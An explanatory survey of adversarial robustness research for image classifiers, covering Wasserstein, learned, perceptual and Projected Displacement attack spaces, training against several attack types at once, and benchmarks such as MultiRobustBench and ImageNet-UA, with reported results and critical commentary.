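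### Moving brightness around

The Wasserstein distance treats an image as a pile of sand, with more sand where the picture is brighter, and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into another. If δᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness that a plan moves from pixel i to pixel j, then

W(x, x′) = minimum over all plans that turn x into x′ of the sum of δᵢⱼ × distance(i, j)

Moving a single white dot across a black background by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance W of 1, and moving it by ten pixels gives 10. The ℓ2 distance is √2 in both cases. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019), Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed an attack space defined by a limit on W. They searched this space with PGD, using an iterative approximation to return to the permitted set after each step.

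Two papers found problems with Wasserstein attacks, one in the search for adversarial images and the other in keeping those images within the permitted set. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found the approximate projection "sometimes too crude", so the search missed stronger attacks. It introduced two replacements, and adversarial training with them produced significantly more robust models. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that a step borrowed from ℓp attacks could produce images outside the permitted set. For example, clipping pixels to the range from 0 to 1 is harmless in a norm ball, but here it can remove brightness that the transport plan was supposed to conserve. The paper's corrected attack easily broke models that had seemed robust.

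A model trained in the same paper against the corrected attack was generally robust to earlier Wasserstein attacks, but not to translation, rotation and blurring on a realistic scale, although such changes are well described as movements of brightness. It failed because these changes require a large limit on the Wasserstein distance. If an image's total brightness is 1, shifting the whole picture by one pixel is a distance of 1, while moving a hundredth of the brightness by one pixel is a distance of only 0.01. A limit large enough for the shift also permits a great deal of arbitrary rearrangement, and no defence had worked at a limit that large. The paper suggests requiring neighbouring parts of the image to move together, which would exclude much of the rearrangement.

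### Learning the attack space from pairs

Nobody has a simple formula for how a street looks in fog or how a room looks under a different lamp, but people can collect pairs of images, one ordinary and one altered. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator g on such pairs. It takes an image x and a list of numbers z, called a code, and returns an altered version of x. The attack space is

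T(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

This is the common form again, with a learned transformation in place of a written one.

The method is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, a second network takes both images in a pair and produces a code z for the difference between them. The generator is trained to rebuild the altered image from the ordinary image and z. Training also penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution, so that a ball around its centre contains most of the useful codes. After training, an attacker can run PGD on z, and researchers can also prove robustness over the ball.

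Wong and Kolter propose two tests of a learned set, to apply to pairs that the generator has not seen. First, for each altered image x̃, some permitted code should reproduce it closely:

minimum over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of d( g(z, x), x̃ ) ≤ a small tolerance

Second, a randomly chosen permitted code should be reasonably likely to produce an image like x̃. The first test matters for attacks, because leaving real alterations out of the set would understate the danger. The second matters when training uses random images from the set. Wong and Kolter proved that a generator passes both tests if it does well enough on its training objective.

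Neither test checks that every image in the set keeps its correct label. A set containing all possible images would pass the first test. A trustworthy set therefore needs a third test, in which people label images from it, including those that an attack has picked out as hardest. Random samples are not enough, because an attacker looks for unusual codes. The pairs also have to resemble the attack. A set learned from natural fog may not include everything an attacker could produce with a smoke machine. Wong and Kolter published their trained generators, so others can inspect the same sets.

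Their main experiment used twelve severe alterations of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, fog and pixelation. They trained several networks and measured accuracy on ordinary altered images, on three kinds of alteration left out of training, and on the worst cases found by searching the learned set. About half of the altered images had codes within 3.9 of the centre, and three quarters had codes within 10.2.

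| Training | Unaltered | Altered | New alterations | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the altered images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
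| Adversarial, on ℓ∞ attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

The last two columns favour the networks trained on the learned set, because the same generator supplied both the training images and the attacks. The new alterations are a fairer comparison, and on these, training on the learned set still did about five percentage points better than training directly on the altered images. Random samples accounted for nearly all of this gain. The adversarial search made a large difference only at the wider limit. Unlike ℓ∞ training, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images by almost nothing.

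Adversarial training had more mixed results with real lighting. Wong and Kolter learned a set of lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and used it to train networks that identify the materials in a scene. Compared with training on the photographs themselves, adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% under the worst lighting within the widest limit, but lowered it from 45.2% to 41.7% under the ordinary lighting changes in the test photographs.

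### Perceptual distance

All these spaces begin with a kind of edit. A perceptual distance compares only the two images, so it can admit noise, a shift and a change of colour at once if each leaves the picture looking much the same. The best-known example is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018. It feeds both images into a trained neural network and compares the activations, the numbers that the network's inner layers compute. In its simplest form,

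d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) is a long list of rescaled activations. Distances of this kind match people's judgements of similarity much better than pixel norms do. Laidlaw and Feizi used LPIPS to compare their attacks, and found that adding a colour change to an ℓ∞ attack made it much stronger with little increase in LPIPS distance, and sometimes with a decrease. A limit on LPIPS would therefore admit combinations that a limit on either edit alone leaves out.

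Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi turned the distance into an attack space in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021):

T(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

This set has an irregular shape, and no quick formula gives the nearest permitted image. One of their attacks therefore maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − λ · max( 0, d(x, x′) − ε )

and raises λ during the search until leaving the set no longer pays. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack to generate the training images.

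They tested the resulting models on types of attack not used in training, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, pixel flow and recolouring. The main result was for union robustness, which counts a model as right on an image only if it is right under every attack. The perceptually trained models scored more than twice as high as the next best model on this measure, but they still failed on most images. The gain is evidence that a perceptual ball overlaps usefully with several other attack spaces, though it does not show that the ball contains them.

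The distance d relies on a neural network that an attacker may be able to fool, an objection Gilmer and colleagues had raised in 2018. Muthukumar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all neural perceptual metrics have this weakness. An attacker might find an image that looks very different from the original to people but is close to it under d, or one that looks the same but is far from it under d. Images of the first kind can enter the attack space with the wrong label, and training on them could cause invariance-based errors. Images of the second kind are attacks that the specification misses.

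Flaws in a perceptual metric are a much stronger objection to defining robustness by perceptual distance than to training with it. If a tester reports robust accuracy within a perceptual ball, every flaw in the metric becomes part of the score's definition. If the metric is used only to generate training images, other attacks can show whether the training worked. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi ran such tests with attack spaces that do not depend on LPIPS.

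One response is to build a more robust metric. Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed two in 2023, R-LPIPS and LipSim, and LipSim has a proof of robustness. Such a proof can bound how much a small perturbation to an image changes the distance, but it cannot show that the distance matches human judgments of similarity. In 2025, Muthukumar and colleagues instead dropped the trained network.

### Distance to a change of class

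Their measure, Projected Displacement, scores a change by how far it moves the input towards a different correct label. Starting from an input x, a direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the first such change. The score of a change δ is

score(x, δ) = largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max( ⟨δ, u⟩, 0 ) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in the direction u. The attack space contains every x + δ with a score of at most 1. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that no change of class can get into this set, so a perfectly accurate model would have perfect robust accuracy. No norm ball with a fixed radius can guarantee this for every input.

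The proof does not say that harmless changes get in. Consider a large plane where the class changes at x₁ = 2, with the input at the origin. An unsafe direction at an angle φ to the horizontal meets the boundary after a distance of 2/cos φ. Taking the largest value over all such directions gives, for a move (a, b),

score = ( a + √(a² + b²) ) / 4

The move (2, 0) reaches the boundary and correctly scores 1. The move (0, 5) runs parallel to the boundary and never changes the class, but it scores 1.25 because its component along the diagonal is about 3.54, while the boundary is only 2.83 away in that direction. The permitted moves satisfy a ≤ 2 − b²/8, a region bounded by a parabola. This region contains the largest safe ℓ2 ball, which has radius 2, and extends without limit away from the boundary. It improves on a norm ball but still excludes many harmless sideways moves.

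In practice nobody knows where the correct label changes, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training data. They store k examples of each class and treat the direction from x to every stored example x̃ of another class as unsafe. They set the distance to the boundary at β‖x̃ − x‖, with β = 1/2, which assumes that the class changes halfway to x̃. A score of at most 1 then means that the altered input is at least as close to x as to any stored example of another class.

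The estimate has the old fault and a new one. The table compares the exact and estimated scores when the only stored example of the other class is at (3, 3) or (6, 0).

| Move from the origin | Class changes | Exact score | Example at (3, 3) | Example at (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | At the boundary | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| (2.9, 0) | Yes | 1.45 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| (0, 5) | No | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0 |
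| (−5, 0) | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the example at (3, 3), the harmless sideways move scores higher than before, and a move that changes the true class is allowed. The example at (6, 0) allows the sideways move, but only because no stored example lies in that direction. More data would not make the estimate exact. If examples filled the whole region beyond x₁ = 2, the halfway rule would give every move twice its exact score. Class changes would no longer be allowed, but (0, 5) would score 2.5. The estimate's accuracy depends on the stored examples, just as the radii that Chowdhury and Urner set from data depend on theirs.

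### Projected Displacement on ImageNet

Muthukumar and colleagues stored 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, giving nearly 50,000 unsafe directions for every input. They then used Projected Displacement to score 30 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, with 5,000 photographs for each, and to score replacing a photograph with one from another class. They scored the same changes with pixel norms and with DreamSim, a recent perceptual metric tuned on human judgements of similarity. Projected Displacement and DreamSim could each separate most corruptions from the changes of class with a single threshold, but the ℓ∞ norm could not. The table gives the scores for one photograph of a lionfish, with a separate scale for each column.

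| Change | ℓ∞ | DreamSim | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of another class | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Change of perspective | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

Noise and blur get low scores, even though they are almost as large in the ℓ∞ norm as a change of class. But brightness, fog and snow all exceed the threshold of 1, so the data-based version still has the fault found on the plane. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that severe weather effects hide much of the picture, which is a fair defence of the score for snow but a less convincing one for brightness. Brightness probably scores high because brightening every pixel also moves the image towards any brighter photograph of another class. The published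 version of the paper, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, includes a similar case: motion blur on a picture of a rose hip scores 1.30, although the picture still shows a rose hip.

The experiment also used easy changes of class. Replacing a photograph with a stored example always scores at least 2 under the halfway rule, and other photographs of the same class may often score high for the same reason. A harder test would use images that have only just changed class, like the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. The corruptions came from fixed recipes, and nobody searched for harmful changes with low scores.

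A variant of the measure counts only the changes inside an outline of the main object. For one photograph, it lowered the score for a corrupted background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the score for a corrupted object from 0.68 to 1.78. If the outlines are right, this variant would suit an attacker who may redraw the background freely, as Gilmer and colleagues did with MNIST digits.

The measure has a practical advantage over perceptual distance. Its permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a program can project onto it efficiently. Existing attacks such as AutoAttack therefore need only a different projection step. Muthukumar and colleagues tested six ImageNet models from RobustBench this way. The best model's robust accuracy was 25% within an ℓ∞ ball of 16/255 and 32% when the attack also had to satisfy the new limit. Another model's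 accuracy rose from 4% to 17%.

These increases do not show that the models handle a wider range of attacks. The second attack space lies inside the first, so true robust accuracy on it cannot be lower. The researchers also found their attacks in the ordinary ℓ∞ ball and projected them onto the new set, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for the new set would often give lower scores. They applied the same limit of 16/255, or about 0.06, to both measures, although their theory justifies a Projected Displacement of up to 1, so the experiment left out the large, harmless changes the measure was designed to allow.

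## Robustness to several known attack types at once

Each attack space described so far covers one kind of change, but an attacker who can recolour a picture can usually warp it too. A defender who knows every attack type the attacker might use still has to decide what it means to withstand them all. Researchers have used at least four definitions, sometimes under similar names.

### Four targets

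Suppose the attacker has k attack types with attack spaces T₁ to Tₖ. The table defines the four targets and applies them to a small example with ten images and three attacks. Without an attack, the model is correct on all ten images. Each attack fools it on three images, and no two attacks fool it on the same image.

| Target | Definition | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | The mean of the k robust accuracies | 70% |
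| Accuracy against the worst single attack | The lowest of the k robust accuracies | 70% |
| Union robustness | The share of images on which the model is right whichever attack is used | 10% |
| Robustness to attacks in sequence | The share of images on which the model is right after any permitted chain of attacks | 10% or 0% |

Only one image survives all three attacks. It might still fall to a combination, such as a slight rotation followed by a slight change of colour, and the last score would then be 0%. If a chain may leave out any of the attacks, the scores always come in the same order:

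sequence ≤ union ≤ worst single attack ≤ average

A model's accuracy under each separate attack does not determine its union robustness, the share of images on which no attack fools it. If three attacks each fool the model on three of ten images, union robustness is 70% when those are the same three images and 10% when they are nine different ones. Testers therefore have to record which images each attack fools the model on. Averaging the accuracies can also hide an attack that nearly always works, since 100%, 100% and 10% average 70%.

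The right target depends on the attacker. If the attacker can try every attack on every image, the target is union robustness. If the attacker has to choose one attack and use it on every image, the target is robustness to the worst single attack. An average makes sense if the defender knows how often each attack occurs and weights the attacks accordingly. The film pirate who mirrors a film, crops it and then adds footage applies attacks in sequence.

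### Why robustness to one attack can exclude robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data, no model can withstand two attack types at once. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise
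- d weak features x₁ to x_d, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α

A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the sum of many weak features can be very informative. The table shows what it takes to reverse each kind of evidence when d = 10,000 and α = 3, so η = 0.03.

| | Strong feature | All weak features together |
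|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a model that uses only this | p₀ | 99.9% |
| Largest single change needed (ℓ∞) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Total change needed (ℓ1) | 2 | 600 |

An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can reverse every weak feature but can barely change the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature but has little effect on the sum of the weak ones. A model can therefore resist the ℓ∞ attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attacker by relying on the sum of the weak ones.

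No model can resist both attacks. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker takes a positive input and lowers every weak feature by 0.06. The strong feature still looks positive, but the weak features now look negative. If the ℓ1 attacker takes a negative input and reverses its strong feature, the result has exactly the same distribution. The model therefore answers "positive" equally often in both cases, although this is correct only in the first. The same holds with the signs exchanged, so the model's accuracies against these two attacks add up to 100%. Its average accuracy against the best possible attacks is at most 50%, which a model can achieve by always giving the same answer.

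Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. They arranged the features in a grid, where a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A model can withstand the shift by ignoring the strong feature's possible positions, but it must rely on the weak features, which the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as the number of possible positions grows. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

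These theorems define the correct answer as the label of the original input, which makes them less worrying for photographs. In the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ example, the attackers turn inputs from opposite classes into inputs that nobody could tell apart, so no labelling could be right about both. People can still recognise a photograph after a small change of either kind, which suggests that a model robust to both could exist. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their data are much simpler than real data, but they hypothesise that current networks rely on superficial patterns that behave like the features in the example.

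### Averaging and taking the worst attack

Tramèr and Boneh tested two simple ways to extend adversarial training to several attack types. Both run every attack separately on each training image, against the current network. Averaging trains the network on all the resulting images, using the mean loss over the attacks, and aims for high average accuracy across them. Worst-case training uses only the resulting image with the highest loss and aims for union robustness.

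The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to about 7.8.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Averaging | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worst attack per image | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without any trade-off, one network could have matched both specialists and reached a union robustness of up to 66.2%. The best network fell about five percentage points short, a real loss but far from the total conflict in the theorem. Its union robustness was only 1.4 points below its ℓ1 accuracy, so the two attacks mostly fooled it on the same images, unlike in the ten-image example. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to learn features that resist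 both attacks.

MNIST was harder. Separate networks withstood ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% of digits, but the best joint network had a union robustness of only 52.4%, partly because the gradient attacks used in training stopped working. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 learns filters that ignore any pixel value below 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST are black, with a value of 0, so changing one slightly has no effect on these filters, and an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can't use the gradient to find which pixels to brighten. PGD with an ℓ2 limit left the ℓ∞-trained network with 78.1% accuracy, while an attack that used only the network's predictions reduced it to 14.0%. The jointly trained networks learned the same filters, so they lowered their training loss partly by disabling the attack. Researchers had thought that training with a strong gradient attack would prevent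 this.

### Combining the attacks at every step

Running the attacks separately also misses some of the attacker's options, because each search stays inside its own norm ball. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged them into one search, called multi steepest descent (MSD):

1. Start with no perturbation and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
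2. From the current perturbation, take one step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every number by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the numbers with the largest gradients.
3. Project each of the three results onto the ball for its own norm.
4. Keep whichever result gives the highest loss.
5. Recompute the gradient there, repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, and train on the final image.

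The search can switch norms along the way, but it always ends inside one of the three balls. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% union robustness for MSD, 40.6% for averaging and 34.9% for worst-case training. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% and worst-case training 42.1%. MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, its union robustness exceeded 50% in about 40% of the training settings they tried, while that of worst-case training exceeded 40% in only 10%.

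MSD's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared when Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, retrained the same type of network with nearly the same limits. They got 43.9% for MSD and 44.0% for worst-case training. The earlier gap probably came more from how well each method had been tuned than from the combined step. MSD still takes less compute, because its three candidate steps share one gradient computation.

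### Cheaper training and brief fine-tuning

Madaan and colleagues had proposed a method that needs less computation, stochastic adversarial training, which picks one norm at random for each batch of images. Croce and Hein went further and left out the ℓ2 attack. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. If the whole ℓ1 ball and the whole ℓ∞ ball lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, every point on a straight line between them does too. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits, the two balls alone contain all ℓ2 changes of up to 0.22. Including the points between them raises this to about 0.6, which is above the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

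Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein checked the prediction. They trained networks with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits, chosen so that the linear argument gave the same ℓ2 radius each time, and the networks had similar ℓ2 robustness. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), runs one attack per batch and favours the norm on which the network is currently doing worse:

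probability of choosing ℓ1 = ℓ1 error / (ℓ1 error + ℓ∞ error)

They compared the methods both for training from scratch and for fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network. The fine-tuning lasted three epochs, or passes through the training data, and started from a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which had a union robustness of 7.7%.

| Method | Time per epoch | Union robustness after fine-tuning | Union robustness from scratch |
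|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 479 s | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Worst attack per image | 466 s | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 306 s | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| One random norm per batch | 161 s | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 160 s | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The differences between methods after fine-tuning are small, and for some methods they are about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so the computation required is a better basis for choosing. Fine-tuning also takes little enough computation to be practical for large networks. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a very large network for three epochs and raised its union robustness from 8.1% to 51.2%, the highest figure reported at the time, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised another network's union robustness from 2.7% to 26.7%. The starting network must already be robust to some type of attack, since fine-tuning an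 ordinary network gave poor results.

### Attacks applied in sequence

A network with good union robustness may still fail when an attacker mixes attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who combines a fraction of each type, such as half the permitted rotation and half the permitted ℓ∞ change. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

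We can again explain the difference with a linear classifier. The damage a norm-limited attack does to the classifier's score is proportional to the attack's budget. Splitting the budget between two norms therefore does a weighted average of the damage each attack would do with the full budget, which is never more than the larger of the two. This limit does not apply to rotations, because they move features around instead of adding to them.

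Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker use each attack's full budget, one after another. Their attacks change hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and add an ℓ∞ perturbation. The attacked image is

x′ = Aₙ( … A₂( A₁(x) ) … )

The order matters. If a pixel has the value 0.5, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.84, while multiplying first gives 0.80. Six attacks can follow one another in 720 orders, too many to try for every training image, so Hsiung and colleagues search for a good order with gradients:

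1. Keep a table of weights that states how strongly each attack belongs at each position in the sequence.
2. Build a blended image by applying, at each position, the weighted average of all the attacks.
3. Compute how the loss on the blended image changes with the weights, and adjust the weights to raise it.
4. Rescale the table so that every row and column adds up to 1, then read off the best single order.

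PGD finds the setting of each attack, such as the angle of rotation, within that attack's limits. Compared with random orders, the learned orders raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. Hsiung and colleagues then trained networks on the composed attacks. Compared with other adversarially trained networks, theirs had 15% to 22% higher robust accuracy against all six attacks together, and 30% to 60% higher against the attacks without the ℓ∞ perturbation.

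Combining attacks makes it harder to ensure that the correct label stays the same. Even if the limits on brightness and contrast are each safe alone, changing both at once may leave a picture too washed out to recognise.

### MultiRobustBench

Papers on robustness to multiple attacks had used different attacks at different strengths, which made their results hard to compare. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models on CIFAR-10 against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, recolouring, pixel flow, smooth "elastic" warping, two attacks on the compressed JPEG form of an image, and changes limited by LPIPS distance. None of the models had been trained on all nine types, so the benchmark partly measures robustness to attack types not used in training.

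The benchmark leaves hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation out of its rankings because Dai and colleagues found them much weaker than recolouring and pixel flow. Their weakness also limits what the results on composed attacks show, since most attacks in those sequences have only one adjustable setting.

Some attacks are harder than others for every model, and a plain minimum or average would mostly reflect the hardest ones. The benchmark therefore divides a model's accuracy on each attack by that of a specialist, a small network trained on that attack alone:

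competitiveness ratio = 100 × model's accuracy / specialist's accuracy

A model with 30% accuracy on an attack where the specialist has 60% gets a ratio of 50. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over all the attacks, and the other by their lowest. The top model on the first leaderboard averages 67.76, but the top model on the second has a lowest ratio of only 3.30.

The figure of 3.30 is the model's accuracy on that attack as a percentage of the specialist's, so it should not be quoted as a robust accuracy. Because the specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model's accuracy on that attack is at most 3.3%. If the specialist scored 60%, the model would score about 2%. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. Union robustness over all 180 attacks is a different measure, but it also cannot exceed 3.3%.

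The benchmark's other measure, the stability constant, shows how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. It compares every attack the model trained on with every test attack whose specialist has an error rate within 3 percentage points, and takes the largest value of

difference in the model's accuracy / difference in the specialists' error rates

If the specialists' error rates are 40% and 42% and the model's accuracies are 60% and 20%, the constant is 40/2 = 20, where lower is better. If the specialists' error rates differ by only 0.02 points, the same drop in accuracy gives 2,000, and some constants on the leaderboard exceed 5,000. Narrowing the range from 3 points to 1 usually made no difference, so the largest values came from attacks of nearly equal difficulty. A small error in measuring a specialist could change the constant considerably. The constant is comparable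 only between models trained on the same attacks.

Results on the benchmark cast doubt on some lessons from single-attack research. When Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes, the two smaller ones generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio but did not reliably raise the lowest. Longer training also raised the average, but the lowest ratio fell. For networks trained on LPIPS attacks, elastic warping largely accounted for these poor worst-case results.

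### Pre-training and adjustable networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pre-trained networks as starting points for fine-tuning, using six image collections, two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning. All training used ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4/255, and the tests added ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow.

Convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, often did better than the now popular attention-based networks. With 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the best starting point was ordinary supervised training on a large labelled collection. Networks that had already been adversarially trained were the best choice when computing power was scarce, but they helped less at larger sizes. These findings apply to small training sets and networks of 5 to 90 million parameters. Accuracy was also measured separately for each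 kind of change, so, as in the ten-image example, union robustness cannot be determined from the results.

Another approach lets one network adjust to the attack. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built a network that takes the expected attack strength ε as a second input. A small added module uses ε to rescale the network's internal activations, and training draws ε at random from five values between 0 and 8/255. The table compares this network, given the correct ε each time, with five specialist networks, each trained at the strength shown. All were tested on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

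| Attack strength | Specialist for that strength | Adjustable network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| 2/255 | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| 4/255 | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| 8/255 | 43.1% | 45.2% |

One network thus roughly replaces five, with only 4.6% more parameters than a single specialist. It worked less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where a larger version scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

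An attacker has no reason to reveal ε. When the network was set for no attack but faced one of strength 8/255, its accuracy was 11.7%. The safe choice is to fix the setting at 8/255, which gives 45.2% accuracy at that strength. Accuracy on unaltered images is then 87.4%, compared with 84.1% for the 8/255 specialist. Covering several strengths of one attack is easier than covering several types, because each smaller ℓ∞ ball lies inside the larger ones. For a network with a fixed setting, union robustness over all five strengths therefore equals robust accuracy at 8/255. Rotations and ℓ1 changes do not nest like this, so a similar network for several attack types would need both the type and the strength of the attack as inputs. Hou and Liu leave estimating even the strength to future work.

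## Robustness to attack types not known in advance

A defender who trains a model against several attack types must choose them in advance, but attackers can use others. An unforeseen attack is a type that the defender neither used nor knew of when building the defence. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of adverts.

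Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, who rewrote the 2019 paper under the same title in 2023, define unforeseen robustness as average accuracy over a distribution 𝒜 of attack types that the defender may not use:

unforeseen robustness = average over test pairs (x, y) and attack types A from 𝒜 of [ 1 if f(x′) = y for all x′ in T_A(x), otherwise 0 ]

Good results on known attacks do not by themselves imply anything about unknown ones. Suppose one model withstands ten attack types, and a second gives the same answers on every input those attacks can produce but wrong answers on every other altered input. Both would score the same on the ten attacks, but the second would score 0% on an attack that produces only inputs the ten cannot. Any conclusion about unknown attacks therefore needs a further assumption. Researchers have assumed that the attacks in a benchmark resemble future ones, that a network's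 internal features change only a little under attack, or that the defender can query an attacker. Others do not try to predict robustness to unknown attacks and instead try to repair the model soon after a new one appears.

### ImageNet-UA in 2019

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA and ran it on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It has six attacks: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping (a smoothed version of pixel flow), changes to an image's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow, and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with a striped texture. PGD adjusts the settings of most of them, such as the brightness of each snowflake. Light snow tuned this way fooled networks more effectively than heavy random snow.

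A weak version of an attack can make a network look robust. One network trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to withstand elastic warping when the warping was slight, but failed when it was stronger. The benchmark therefore uses six strengths of each attack. The weakest hardly affects a specialist trained against that attack, and the strongest either pushes the specialist's accuracy below 25% or starts to confuse people. The score for attack A is

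score(A) = 100 × sum of the model's six accuracies / sum of the specialists' six accuracies

The overall score is the mean over the six attacks. Like the ratios in MultiRobustBench, it is relative to specialists, not an accuracy. The table shows the results as Kang and colleagues increased the strength of ℓ∞ training.

| ε in ℓ∞ training | Accuracy without attack | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Score on the six unseen attacks |
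|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to 4/255, both scores rose. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the score on unseen attacks fell by almost five, and at 32/255 the unseen score was down to 31.8. Choosing a network by its ℓ∞ score would therefore have meant choosing one that did worse against unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues concluded that heavy training fits the network to ℓ∞ attacks at the expense of others. Part of the fall is probably because the network also made more mistakes on unaltered images. But from 4/255 to 32/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell by about a sixth while the unseen score fell by a quarter, so those mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it.

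Training against ℓ2 changes worked better, peaking at 50.7 on the unseen attacks. One of these six attacks is ℓ1, which is closely related to ℓ2, so the comparison slightly favours ℓ2 training.

### The larger benchmark of 2023

The 2023 version uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and has nineteen attacks, none limited by a norm on the pixels. Eight core attacks determine the score. Four of them (JPEG, elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise) remain from 2019. The other four overlay a wood-grain pattern ("wood"), split the picture into bars and shift their colours ("glitch"), cover it with coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"), or make it blocky ("pixel"). Defenders may tune their methods on the remaining eleven attacks, but they may not train on the core attacks or block the attacker's access to gradients.

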